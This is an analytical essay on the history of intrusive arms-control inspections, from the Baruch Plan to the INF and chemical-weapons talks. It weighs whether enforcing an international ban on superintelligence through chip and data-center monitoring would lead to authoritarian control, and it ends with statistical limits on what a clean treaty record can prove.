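# Intrusive arms-control inspections and national sovereignty: what the record shows and how far it applies to AI data centers

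## What on-site inspection is and how rival states came to accept it

In an on-site inspection, a country lets foreign officials enter to check that its government is keeping a treaty, usually one that limits weapons. Such inspections now come up in the debate over banning superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. Some people argue that enforcing a ban would require global surveillance and end in authoritarian rule. Others reply that foreign inspectors have worked inside sensitive sites under nuclear and chemical weapons treaties for decades without that result.

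### Sovereignty and the tools of inspection

Sovereignty is a state's legal authority over its own territory, including the right to decide which outside obligations it accepts. A government that signs a treaty admitting inspectors uses that right to limit its own authority. While the treaty binds it, foreign officials may enter places from which it could otherwise bar them. In 1986, at a conference in Stockholm on reducing the risk of war in Europe, 35 states recorded both the right and the limit. The OSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986) reaffirmed the "sovereign equality of States". A chairman's statement, reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library (1986), recalled the states' right to join or not to join treaties and added that they would not use this right to get around the inspections they had just accepted.

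A state may legally consent to inspection but do so reluctantly. A weak state may sign because a strong one has threatened its trade or borders, and the signature alone does not show whether that happened.

Most inspection systems start from a declaration, a state's formal report of the sites, materials or equipment that a treaty covers. Under the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, for example, governments report how much nuclear material they have and where they keep it (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). An inspectorate, which is either an international organization such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) or the other party to the treaty, then sends inspectors to check the report. In a routine inspection, they visit a declared site on a schedule or at short notice, even if no one suspects cheating. They might measure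 the uranium at a fuel plant and compare the result with the plant's records.

Routine inspections cover the sites a state declares, so a state that cheats can leave its secret site off the declaration. The IAEA's older system concentrated on declared facilities, and Baker found that it repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Challenge inspections are meant to close this gap. A state that suspects another of a violation, such as making nerve gas at a pesticide factory, can request a short-notice inspection of any site, declared or not.

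Hosts worry that inspectors will see things unrelated to the inspection. The usual solution is managed access, a set of agreed limits, such as a shroud over a machine or a fixed route through a building, that protect secrets while still letting inspectors answer their question. The idea had already come up in 1962, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev feared that inspectors would spy on their way to a suspected nuclear test site. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, US President Kennedy (1963) replied that he would accept any reasonable security precaution on the journey, as long as the inspectors could confirm that they had reached the right place and could move freely within a small area once there.

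States can also watch each other without sending in inspectors, using national technical means (their own monitoring tools, mainly satellites). Under some of their arms treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union relied on these alone to count each other's weapons.

### What would count as authoritarian control

The word "authoritarian" is too vague to test against a historical record, so it helps to split it into three outcomes. An inspectorate might exceed its mandate, for example if officials sent to weigh plutonium began giving orders on matters outside their authority under the treaty. A government might use a treaty to repress its own people, for example by using search powers from the law that implements it against journalists. Or strong states might use inspections to dominate weak ones, forcing them to open their laboratories while refusing inspections at home.

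Spying by inspectors does not fit neatly into this scheme. An inspector who passes notes on air defenses to an intelligence service has exceeded the mandate, but that alone does not give one state control over another. The spying becomes domination if a strong state uses the notes to coerce or bomb the weaker one. Expense, disruption and lost trade secrets are real drawbacks of inspection, and governments have fought hard over them, but they are not authoritarian control.

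Arms inspectors do not bring an army, so a government that stops consenting can shut them out. This makes it hard for an inspectorate to tyrannize anyone, but it may also make it hard to stop a determined cheat. A clean record on the three outcomes would therefore not settle whether inspections work.

### 1946: owning the atom instead of inspecting it

Western resistance to foreign inspectors dates back to at least the 1920s. Kokeyev and Androsov (1990), in *Verification*, cite American instructions from 1926 stating that the United States would not tolerate inspection by foreign bodies or individuals. By their account, the Soviet government first officially proposed on-site inspection in March 1928, for cases of well-founded suspicion, and most Western states rejected the draft the following year. Both men worked for the Soviet Foreign Ministry and had reason to present Soviet policy favorably,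 but the American instructions they cite come from the US government's own published papers.

The atomic bomb made the question urgent. Early in 1946 the State Department asked five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, how the world might control atomic energy. The consultants first studied inspection, but their report, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), rejected it as the sole safeguard. It is better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after Dean Acheson, who led the committee above the consultants, and David Lilienthal, who chaired them.

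The consultants saw that peaceful and military atomic work run through largely the same steps. If every nation ran its own plants and merely promised not to make bombs, inspectors would have to cover every stage from the mine onward and know each operation as well as the people running it. The consultants estimated that a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium as a gas, would need 300 inspectors. These inspectors would have to check people of every rank as well as instruments, and keep track of where scientists and many technologists worked, "probably including students". The consultants expected serious friction over so many privileged foreigners asking questions, and thought Americans would find the prying about as obnoxious as anyone else would. They also doubted that able people would take the job. These concerns, raised by people who wanted international control, come close to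 the police-state objection in the present dispute.

Their remedy was to transfer the dangerous work from nations to an international body. As the Carnegie Endowment (2005) summarizes the plan, an International Atomic Development Authority would own and control all uranium mining, processing, conversion and enrichment, and nations would do only the safe work, under license. The inspectors' task would be far easier because they would no longer have to show that a government was misusing its enrichment plant. Having one at all would be a violation. Fewer people would need watching, but a whole industry would have to come under international ownership.

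*The Baruch Plan* (1946), the American proposal that the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations that June, added swift penalties for violators. It also called for an end, in this one field, to the veto that any of the five great powers could use to block them. National atomic agencies would be subordinate to the Authority as far as its work required. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the control system was operating. Baruch dismissed objections as "mouthings about narrow sovereignty". The proposed Authority would have held far more power than any later arms inspectorate.

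Soviet diplomats wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first. In *Text of Speech Delivered by A.Y. Vyshinsky at the General Assembly* (1947), Vyshinsky complained that the United States demanded immediate control over raw materials, which other countries had, but postponed control over the final stages of production, where it held a monopoly. He said an international owner would serve the majority of its members, "on whose benevolent attitude the Soviet Union cannot count". He also quoted British atomic scientists who wanted guarantees that inspection would not grow into "an elaborate system of espionage".

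So Vyshinsky was predicting two of the three outcomes, an inspectorate with too much power and domination by the strongest state. His sincerity is doubtful. The Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister Molotov did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable. Kokeyev and Androsov concede that Soviet proposals of the time had to let the Soviet Union catch up in atomic research if the Americans refused a complete ban. The American consultants had accepted that their plan, once in full operation, would remove nearly all of the American advantage. But the British scientists had raised the same objection as Vyshinsky, so it did not depend on his sincerity. The plan never took effect, so nobody found out how such an Authority would have behaved.

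### Three inspections or seven

The quarrel over spying continued into the 1950s. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "open skies", a plan to let each side photograph the other from the air. Soviet leaders refused, according to Kokeyev and Androsov, because the pictures would help American bombers and missiles find their targets.

In the summer of 1958, as part of the effort to ban nuclear tests, Western and Soviet scientists concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, describe how the talks then stalled over ambiguous signals. Instruments could not always distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake, so American negotiators wanted inspectors to visit the site. They soon pressed harder for this because new American data, which later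 proved misleading, suggested that the scientists had understated the difficulty. Officials in Washington also saw inspection as a way to open up Soviet society to "qualified observers", in Eisenhower's phrase, which gave the Soviets some reason for suspicion.

The bargaining came down to a yearly quota. The figures below come from TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*, the leaders' letters and American diplomatic records.

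| Date | Western demand, inspections per year | Soviet offer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | about 20 | none |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | 7 | 3 |
| July 1963 | none, in a ban that left out underground tests | none |

A misunderstanding made things worse. Late in 1962, Soviet officials came away from two informal conversations with the American negotiator Arthur Dean believing he had offered two to four inspections, but Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, no interpreter had been present. Khrushchev thought he was accepting an American offer, and Kennedy had to tell him there had been none.

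By April 1963 the two sides were four inspections a year apart. In a joint letter, sent in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), Kennedy and the British prime minister Harold Macmillan told Khrushchev that this difference "should not be impossible to resolve". Kennedy was privately willing to consider six inspections, or even five. The letter also described a deadlock over what to settle first. Khrushchev wanted to fix the number before the details, while the Western leaders would not commit to a number until they knew how an inspection would run. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on a July 15 meeting in Moscow records that Khrushchev told the American and British envoys he would permit no inspections. Three weeks later the three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under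 water. Underground testing, which would have required inspectors to police a ban, stayed legal and became routine.

In *Proving the Negative*, an article on what arms control can teach designers of AI agreements, Daley (2026) treats both three and seven as political judgments about how much doubt a government should tolerate. That seems right. Even the earlier American figure of 20, which looks technical, came from a decision to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, and no measurement determined that fraction. It is less clear that a compromise between three and seven would have saved the comprehensive ban. In January 1963 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that inspection was in general unnecessary and that he was offering it only to get an agreement. In his memoirs, which Burr and Montford quote, he gave the blunter reason that inspectors "would have discovered that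 we were in a relatively weak position." They could have discovered this even if they found no violation.

### The Soviet turn

Soviet policy on inspection changed within a few years of Mikhail Gorbachev taking power in 1985. A wish to hide military weakness cannot fully explain why the Soviet Union had resisted inspection, because its arsenal had caught up with the American one well before 1985. Gorbachev and his allies had to overcome opposition from the KGB and the armed forces, which had remained secretive even after the arsenal caught up.

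The change was uneven across negotiations. In June 1986, Soviet negotiators in chemical weapons talks still held that complying with a request to inspect a suspected site should be "entirely voluntary", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stall on Chemical Arms, U.S. Aides Say*. Douglas Feith, the Pentagon official following the talks, said they seemed to believe it was "their sovereign right to cheat". Yet before the Stockholm conference closed that September, the Soviet ambassador there, Oleg Grinevsky, announced that his government could agree to on-site inspections. He explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets OK On-Site Checks in Breakthrough at Talks* that it would have no right to refuse them within an agreed quota: "Until the quota has been used up, we would have to accept them".

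The Stockholm agreement covered troop movements and exercises in Europe, and its inspection quota was small. Lundin, in a policy brief for the Toda Peace Institute, judges that the agreement mattered more for the principle than for any protection against surprise attack, and recalls that military establishments in several countries had resisted it, "not only in Moscow". States had to invite foreign observers to their larger exercises but did not have to show them restricted locations or defense sites.

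Larger steps followed quickly. The INF Treaty of 1987 brought inspectors to intermediate-range missile sites, and the two governments later extended inspection to long-range missiles, which mattered more to them. Baker finds that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems succeeded weaker ones. By November 1987 Soviet negotiators had also accepted the principle of on-site inspection for a chemical weapons ban, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Move Toward Pact to Ban Chemical Arms*. Burck, in *Recent Progress Toward Chemical Disarmament*, noted that some American officials had championed tough inspection demands, fully confident that Moscow would refuse them. Moscow had now adopted those demands, and the American military was arguing intensely over whether it could accept them.

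## The case that enforcing an AI ban would require a global police state

In 1946 the American consultants on atomic energy feared that inspectors would have to keep track of scientists and even students. Opponents of an AI ban similarly fear that inspectors would have to keep track of computers, an argument the AI researcher Matthew Barnett laid out in 2023.

Some campaigners were then asking for a very long halt. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn that AI could wipe out humanity, wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs (the computations that produce AI models from data). Barnett defined an indefinite pause as legal restrictions, with no fixed end date, that delay advanced AI by more than ten years compared with an open market. By advanced AI he meant systems that could cheaply do nearly all human intellectual work. He put the chance of such restrictions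 at between 10 and 50 percent. His argument concerns only an indefinite pause, and he said he was quite uncertain about a brief one.

### Barnett's argument

Barnett argues that a country that broke the ban could put AI to work in place of people and might, within a decade, become richer than the rest of the world combined. He compares this with tax havens, which governments have tried to stop more than once. They persist because a small country gains too much from undercutting everyone else to give it up. The reward for building advanced AI would be much larger, so Barnett expects that somebody would eventually build it in a world without a strong central authority. Some countries might also refuse to join the ban, and its members might then have to go to war with them.

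Barnett thinks advanced AI will not always need an enormous data center, so the members could not rely on watching for enormous data centers. His benchmark is the human brain, which runs on about 12 watts. The researcher Joseph Carlsmith's middle estimate of the computing needed to match a brain is around 10^15 arithmetic operations (FLOP) per second. A billion seconds at that rate, or about 32 years, comes to 10^24 FLOP. Barnett concluded that developers should eventually be able to train a human-level AI with about that much computation, which in 2023 cost on the order of $1 million. He also cited two estimates which suggested that the cost would keep falling. One found that the price of computation had halved every two or three years since 1945. The other found that better computer vision algorithms had halved the computation needed for a given result about every nine months, with wide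 uncertainty.

So a ban that began with a few giant sites would have to cover smaller and smaller ones. Governments can find the factories that make better chips, but Barnett thought algorithmic progress came mostly from small experiments and from insights that researchers share with each other. To stop that progress too, governments would have to monitor researchers all over the world and police what people ordinarily regard as free speech.

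Barnett doubts that independent governments would keep this up against such a temptation to cheat. He concludes that a worldwide police state is plausibly the only way to sustain an indefinite pause for more than a few decades, though he calls that conclusion uncertain. He says he is not accusing advocates of a pause of wanting a police state, but he argues that their policy would fail in the long run without one.

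The brain comparison is the weakest part of the argument. Evolution has already shaped a child's brain at birth, and a developer would have to reproduce that head start before 10^24 FLOP could be enough. But the argument holds even if the true figure is a thousand times higher, because falling costs would still make that much computation affordable, though later.

A harder objection came from Zach Stein-Perlman, who replied to Barnett in 2023 that people and states would almost certainly give up a pause before they accepted totalitarianism. If so, campaigning for a pause hardly raises the risk of a police state. Barnett had partly allowed for this, writing that his argument could be read as showing either that a long pause is infeasible or that it would be terrible, and that both count against asking for one. Both do, but not equally. A ban that lapses after fifteen years would still have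 delayed AI by fifteen years, though Barnett warns that AI might then leap forward as developers use the computing power accumulated in the meantime. A police state might do damage that outlasts the ban. Barnett's example is East Germany, whose political culture still differs from the West's decades after reunification.

His conclusion also depends on how likely an AI catastrophe is. He agreed that it would be worse than a global police state, and that the choice would look different if one were clearly imminent. In 2023 he found the arguments for catastrophe too abstract, and pointed out that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, seemed to understand ordinary morality about as well as an adult. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is more likely could accept everything he says about enforcement and still want the ban.

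### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Barnett took the picture of a police state from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which is about dangerous technology in general. The paper compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

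A real atomic bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which take a large industrial effort to produce. In Bostrom's best-known example, physicists instead discover that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by running a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Inspecting enrichment plants would then be useless, because nobody would need one to make a bomb.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization moves far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom uses that term for roughly the world as it is now, in which police cannot reliably stop small groups before they act, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly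 for it.

If a handful of people could destroy a city, or worse, stopping nearly all of them in time would take extraordinarily thorough policing. Bostrom illustrates this with the "freedom tag", a collar fitted with cameras and microphones that everyone must wear. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a police unit. Bostrom's paper also describes dangers that come from states, such as a weapon that gives an advantage to whoever strikes first. Watching every citizen would do little about these dangers, which call for stronger global governance.

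AI could fall into either group. As long as only governments and very large companies can train the most dangerous systems, enforcing a ban is mainly a problem between states. It becomes the glass-and-metal problem if the cost of training falls as far as Barnett expects.

Bostrom describes the tag without recommending it. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. He holds that to survive any black ball that a small group could use, a civilization would need surveillance of nearly everyone, in some cases before the invention appears. He sees this as a reason to consider building such a capacity, but does not conclude that this reason outweighs the dangers. He deliberately gave the tag an Orwellian name. He also warns of "turnkey totalitarianism", the risk a society takes by building the machinery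 even if nobody intends to use it for totalitarian rule.

### Who would do the permitted research

In 2025, Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, made an argument that does not depend on falling costs. He was debating the physicist Max Tegmark in an exchange that the podcast's host, Shapira, published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Tegmark's organization, the Future of Life Institute, had called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it.

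Ball argued that scientists cannot reach agreement on whether such a system is safe by speculating. Somebody has to build it, or at least large parts of it, and study it in a constrained setting. Under a ban, only a group with official permission could do that work, which would create a monopoly, "perhaps a global governmental cartel of some kind". Ball thought this could be dangerous in its own right.

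This is a serious problem for any ban that is meant to end. A ban could avoid the cartel by permitting nobody to do the research, but if Ball is right about how scientists learn, they would then never reach the agreement needed to lift it. The American consultants of 1946 deliberately chose a monopoly as easier than policing national plants. A monopoly on superintelligence research would be more valuable than a uranium plant. If the research succeeded, the group with the permit would have the only superintelligence, and the governments behind it could dominate all the others.

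How far the argument holds depends on how much researchers can learn from weaker systems, which a ban would leave legal. Ball's premise that someone must build most of the dangerous system before judging it safe is plausible, but he gave little support for it.

In his first reply, Tegmark did not address the cartel but proposed regulating AI like medicines. Companies would have to satisfy independent experts that a system was safe enough before they sold it, and the law would not need to define superintelligence. That would leave many companies in the field, which partly addresses Ball's worry. Ball answered that a regulator for such a general technology would probably end up with very broad authority. He expected that in a democracy, rules against catastrophe would soon expand to forbid job losses, and threatened industries would use them to block change.

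### Washington's objection

The US government has a more basic objection, which is to any international authority over AI. Its officials now call AI in general "super intelligence", the name President Trump prefers, so their statements cover far more than the superhuman systems a ban would target.

In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, urged countries to pursue "innovation sovereignty", which he described as the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) presented the speech as a rejection of efforts to build a global framework. On September 22 Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected a "globalist scheme" to rein in AI (Revell, 2026, *Trump rebrands AI, rejects 'globalist scheme' to control tech*). That week Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security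 Council that there was no reason to pause AI development or confine it within new global structures, and that countries should make their own rules (Anadolu Ajansı, *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*). He also wrote on X that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

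Kratsios's objection concerns who makes the rules, so it would apply just as much to an inspectorate that never harmed anyone. A treaty need not take that power away from a state, because a state can decline to sign. These statements therefore show that the United States did not want to consent in 2026, which is a very large obstacle to a worldwide ban but not evidence that a ban would lead to tyranny.

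Washington is also willing to control AI computing abroad when it makes the rules itself. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese entities rent computing power. Such export controls set conditions on access to American technology without sending inspectors anywhere, but they show that some states face outside restrictions even without a treaty.

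### The US-China dialogue of 2026

In the same week as Kratsios's speech, the United States agreed with China to hold regular talks about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported that the agreement was made during Xi Jinping's state visit and that the next round of talks would be in November (*Urgent*, 2026). The White House promised an exchange "by November 2026" but, according to Stan, did not define an incident. The White House called the forum the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while the Chinese foreign ministry called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

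Officials spoke of a "next" exchange because they had already held one. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesman said the first dialogue on AI took place within the eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

China and the United States both signaled what they wanted to discuss at their AI talks in November. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed three topics in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US and China discuss in November's AI dialogue"). The two countries would agree on a common way to grade risks. They would also agree which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should follow if a government failed to report one. Finally, they would place AI governance in a wider framework that gave other countries a voice. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected to cover checks on advanced models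 before release and human authority over consequential decisions, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Neither list includes verification, a way for each government to check what the other is doing. The Chinese idea of consequences for failing to report comes closest, but a government can punish an unreported incident only if it finds out about it.

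Public accounts do not establish that the November exchange took place. EconoTimes reported on November 17 that the governments had still not announced a date. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later and discussed AI. Trump said afterwards that they favored "minimum guardrails" but had not gone into what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent then said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. AsiaOne's report of his remarks mentions "other safeguards" but no means of checking compliance. None of these accounts describes a session of the dialogue. The Brookings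 Institution's announcement of a discussion scheduled for November 23, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), does not settle whether one took place.

It is also not established that officials discussed verification, though they may have done so in private. In public, they described a way to warn each other, with each government deciding for itself what to pass on. Governments would give up hardly any sovereignty under such an arrangement, which may be why an administration so hostile to global governance could accept it.

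### Tyranny in itself, tyranny by growth, and failure without growth

Critics of a ban often run together three claims about inspection that need different evidence.

Some objections imply that admitting foreign inspectors to a sensitive site is tyrannical in itself. Barnett, Bostrom and Ball do not argue this. Trump's phrase "globalist scheme" has a similar tone, although he and Kratsios were objecting to foreign authority in general and said little about inspectors. This is the easiest of the three claims to test, because many countries have hosted arms inspectors for decades.

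One argument is that inspection would expand into tyranny even if it began harmlessly. Bostrom's turnkey warning and Ball's forecast that a safety regulator would not stay narrow are both versions of it. Barnett cites Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power as a precedent for temporary measures that last, since it was planned for three months but became part of a permanent exit. Testing the argument requires checking whether inspectorates gained powers over time, who agreed to those gains, and whether governments turned inspection laws against their own citizens. Growth in powers alone would not prove the claim, since states may have had good reasons to consent to each extension.

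Barnett's main claim is that inspection fails unless it expands, which could be true even if every past arms inspector had behaved perfectly. Making material for a nuclear bomb still takes an industrial plant, so nuclear inspectors have never had to search ordinary homes for enrichment equipment. AI inspectors might one day have to search homes for computers, but only if dangerous training became cheap enough and governments then chose to extend the search rather than let the ban lapse.

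## The case that arms-control inspections disprove this

Advocates of a ban usually answer the police-state objection by pointing to weapons treaties. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do so on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, they write that banning one more technology would not make the world totalitarian, "any more than nuclear arms treaties led to totalitarianism."

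They point out that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technologies and have used it on chemical weapons. They argue that restricting one more research program would matter a great deal to the AI industry but would hardly change how much power governments have. They do not want a low standard for state intervention, but think superintelligence meets any reasonable one. Their ban would bind governments as well as companies, so it would not hand the technology to the state.

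Building a leading AI system now takes an extraordinary number of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that while this remains true, a ban need not intrude on ordinary people any more than controls on nuclear weapons technology do. They concede that meaningful AI development might be possible on a consumer laptop in ten years if chips and algorithms keep improving, so they would stop those improvements too.

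Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, makes a similar case in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), which proposes a "trust but verify" agreement modeled on nuclear arms control. A single Dutch company builds the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require, a Taiwanese company makes nearly all of those chips, and satellites can photograph the data centers. Miotti warns that within a few years the resources needed to build superintelligence could shrink until monitoring becomes impossible. The advocates therefore accept much of Barnett's forecast about falling costs. They disagree with him about whether governments can act in time and then halt the technology's development.

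### The comparison with other industries

A related reply is that governments already do this sort of thing at home. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains about a small minority who hear a call for a "global totalitarian surveillance state" in any proposal for ordinary enforcement, and writes that they are describing existing policy in many sectors. He was defending export controls on AI chips and similar limits on their spread, which are much milder than a ban.

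The blogger Scott Alexander defended Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China to slow AI development, in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026). Under the plan, chip factories, their customers and data centers would register with the government and submit to inspections. Alexander compares this to how the United States already regulates the sedative Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register and admit inspectors, and pharmacists enter each sale in a database that doctors can read. The system causes paperwork and occasional shortages, but most people never notice it. Alexander guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to about the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance.

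The comparison fits Plan A's registration rules better than its shutdown software. That software would eventually let either Washington or Beijing halt the chips at any time, and no foreign government has that power over American drug factories.

Alexander also mentions a less comforting precedent, the American ban on cocaine, which led to no-knock raids and stop-and-frisk searches. Xanax enforcement is probably less intrusive because regulators mostly deal with licensed businesses that want to keep their licenses, while cocaine police are looking for people who can hide the product in a pocket. Large AI clusters currently resemble the Xanax factories. If training becomes as cheap as Barnett expects, enforcing a ban could resemble the search for cocaine.

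### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument from precedent runs as follows:

1. Nuclear and chemical weapons treaties have put foreign inspectors inside sensitive sites for decades.
2. Those inspections did not lead to authoritarian control.
3. Enforcing a ban on superintelligence would need no more intrusion than those treaties did, as long as advanced AI requires large numbers of specialized chips.
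4. Therefore, enforcing a ban would not lead to authoritarian control.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because something that has not happened in a handful of cases may still be likely in the next one. The premises do refute the claim that intrusive inspection *always* leads to tyranny, since one counterexample is enough. Some people come close to making that claim, including the critics Alexander was answering, who called chip regulation an "Orwellian dystopia", but Barnett, Bostrom and Ball did not make it.

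Some advocates draw a more modest conclusion. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and which has drafted a treaty to stop superintelligence. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) told his audience that similar measures "have been done before to some extent", but that he was not promising everything would be fine. He listed several differences from nuclear weapons: private companies build AI, whereas governments own nuclear weapons; more useful AI systems are also more dangerous; and much of the world does not yet regard AI as dangerous. He thought one difference would help a ban on superintelligence: a nuclear arsenal gives its owner an advantage, but a superintelligence that nobody can control would kill its makers too.

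Critics attack the third premise most directly. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, thedavidsj writes as an expert on AI workloads who advised the US government on chip export controls. Large quantities of uranium have two main uses, bombs and electricity, so a government can monitor uranium without monitoring everyone who uses electricity. AI chips have countless legitimate uses. thedavidsj spent months looking for a technical way to detect the dangerous uses without monitoring the rest, and concluded that there probably was none. thedavidsj fears that whoever ran a more intrusive system could use it to make authoritarian rule permanent, but still accepts some export controls and customer checks, so the disagreement is over how severe the controls should be.

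The third premise has another gap, because none of the precedents MIRI names for controlling research is an inspection treaty. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement names precedents for most of the articles, such as the START I missile treaty for gathering chips into monitored sites and the Chemical Weapons Convention for challenge inspections. For the draft's limits on research into better AI algorithms, however, it cites mostly American law, including the "born secret" doctrine of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is classified from the moment it exists. The precedents are therefore much better for data centers than for researchers, and Barnett's fears about free speech were about researchers.

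### What a clean record can prove

Surgeons face a similar problem when a new operation has not yet harmed anyone. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a quick rule that after *n* operations without a given complication, the risk could still be as high as 3/*n*. The rule works only when *n* is above 30. For three treaties it gives a risk of 100 percent, so a sample that small needs the exact formula.

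Suppose every inspection treaty has the same chance *p* of ending in authoritarian control, and that what happens under one treaty has no bearing on the others. The chance that *n* treaties all end well is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is high, a long clean run would be very surprising. The usual convention is to rule out any value of *p* that would make the run less than 5 percent likely. The highest value left solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives

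*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Treaties, none with a bad outcome | Highest risk not ruled out |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 33 | 9% |
| 299 | 1% |

If none of the IAEA Additional Protocol, the Chemical Weapons Convention and New START ended badly, that would still be compatible with a 63 percent risk per treaty, because at that rate three treaties in a row would end well about one time in twenty. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Trust but Quantify* scores the verification rules of 31 agreements, and if none of those had ended badly, the upper bound on the risk would be 9 percent. Lowering it to 1 percent would take 299 treaties without a bad ending. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts only about 225 arms control agreements of any kind since 1713, and some of those relied on governments' own reports rather than inspectors.

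A bound of 63 percent does not mean that the risk is probably near 63 percent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds out of caution can backfire in making decisions, and recommends starting from everything already known about the risk. With only three cases, the estimate depends heavily on the starting point. Starting by treating every risk from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely gives an average estimate of 20 percent. Another standard starting point, also meant to assume very little, gives 12.5 percent. Someone with good reasons to think inspectors harmless would end up with a far lower estimate, but it would rest mostly on those reasons rather than on the three cases.

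### Why even these bounds are too generous

O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* explains that the formula requires independent cases and a constant probability. Arms treaties meet neither condition. Several were between the United States and the Soviet Union, or later Russia, and negotiators copied procedures that had worked before. If INF inspections went smoothly, New START inspections probably would too, so the second success adds less evidence than an independent case would. In the extreme case where all the treaties succeed or fail together, 33 of them count as one and the bound rises to 95 percent.

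Treaties also differ in how much access they give inspectors, so a long list of mild ones can make the record look reassuring without testing anything as intrusive as an AI ban. Even a strong treaty may include powers that nobody has used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention authorizes challenge inspections, but that none has taken place. The convention's record therefore cannot show how safe such inspections would be.

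The most serious problem is selection. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) start from the fact that inspectors who can see whether a state is cheating can often see other things as well, such as how to attack a base. A deal needs enough monitoring to keep cheating from being too tempting, but not so much that the other side learns enough to prefer attacking or building up its own arms. Governments can agree on inspections only if some level of monitoring meets both conditions, so the record of inspections leaves out the cases where none did. Coe and Vaynman expect more room for agreement where civilian firms own the sites and a free press has already published much of what an inspector might learn, and less where the sites are military and the government is secretive.

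They find this pattern in the Cold War. Most agreements covered weapons that each side could count without entering the other's territory, and the superpowers accepted inspectors only in the rare cases where they thought inspections would expose little. The 1963 test ban also fits, since it left out underground tests. The treaties now cited as precedents are therefore mostly ones whose hosts had already judged the inspectors tolerable, while the deals that looked dangerous were never made and left no record.

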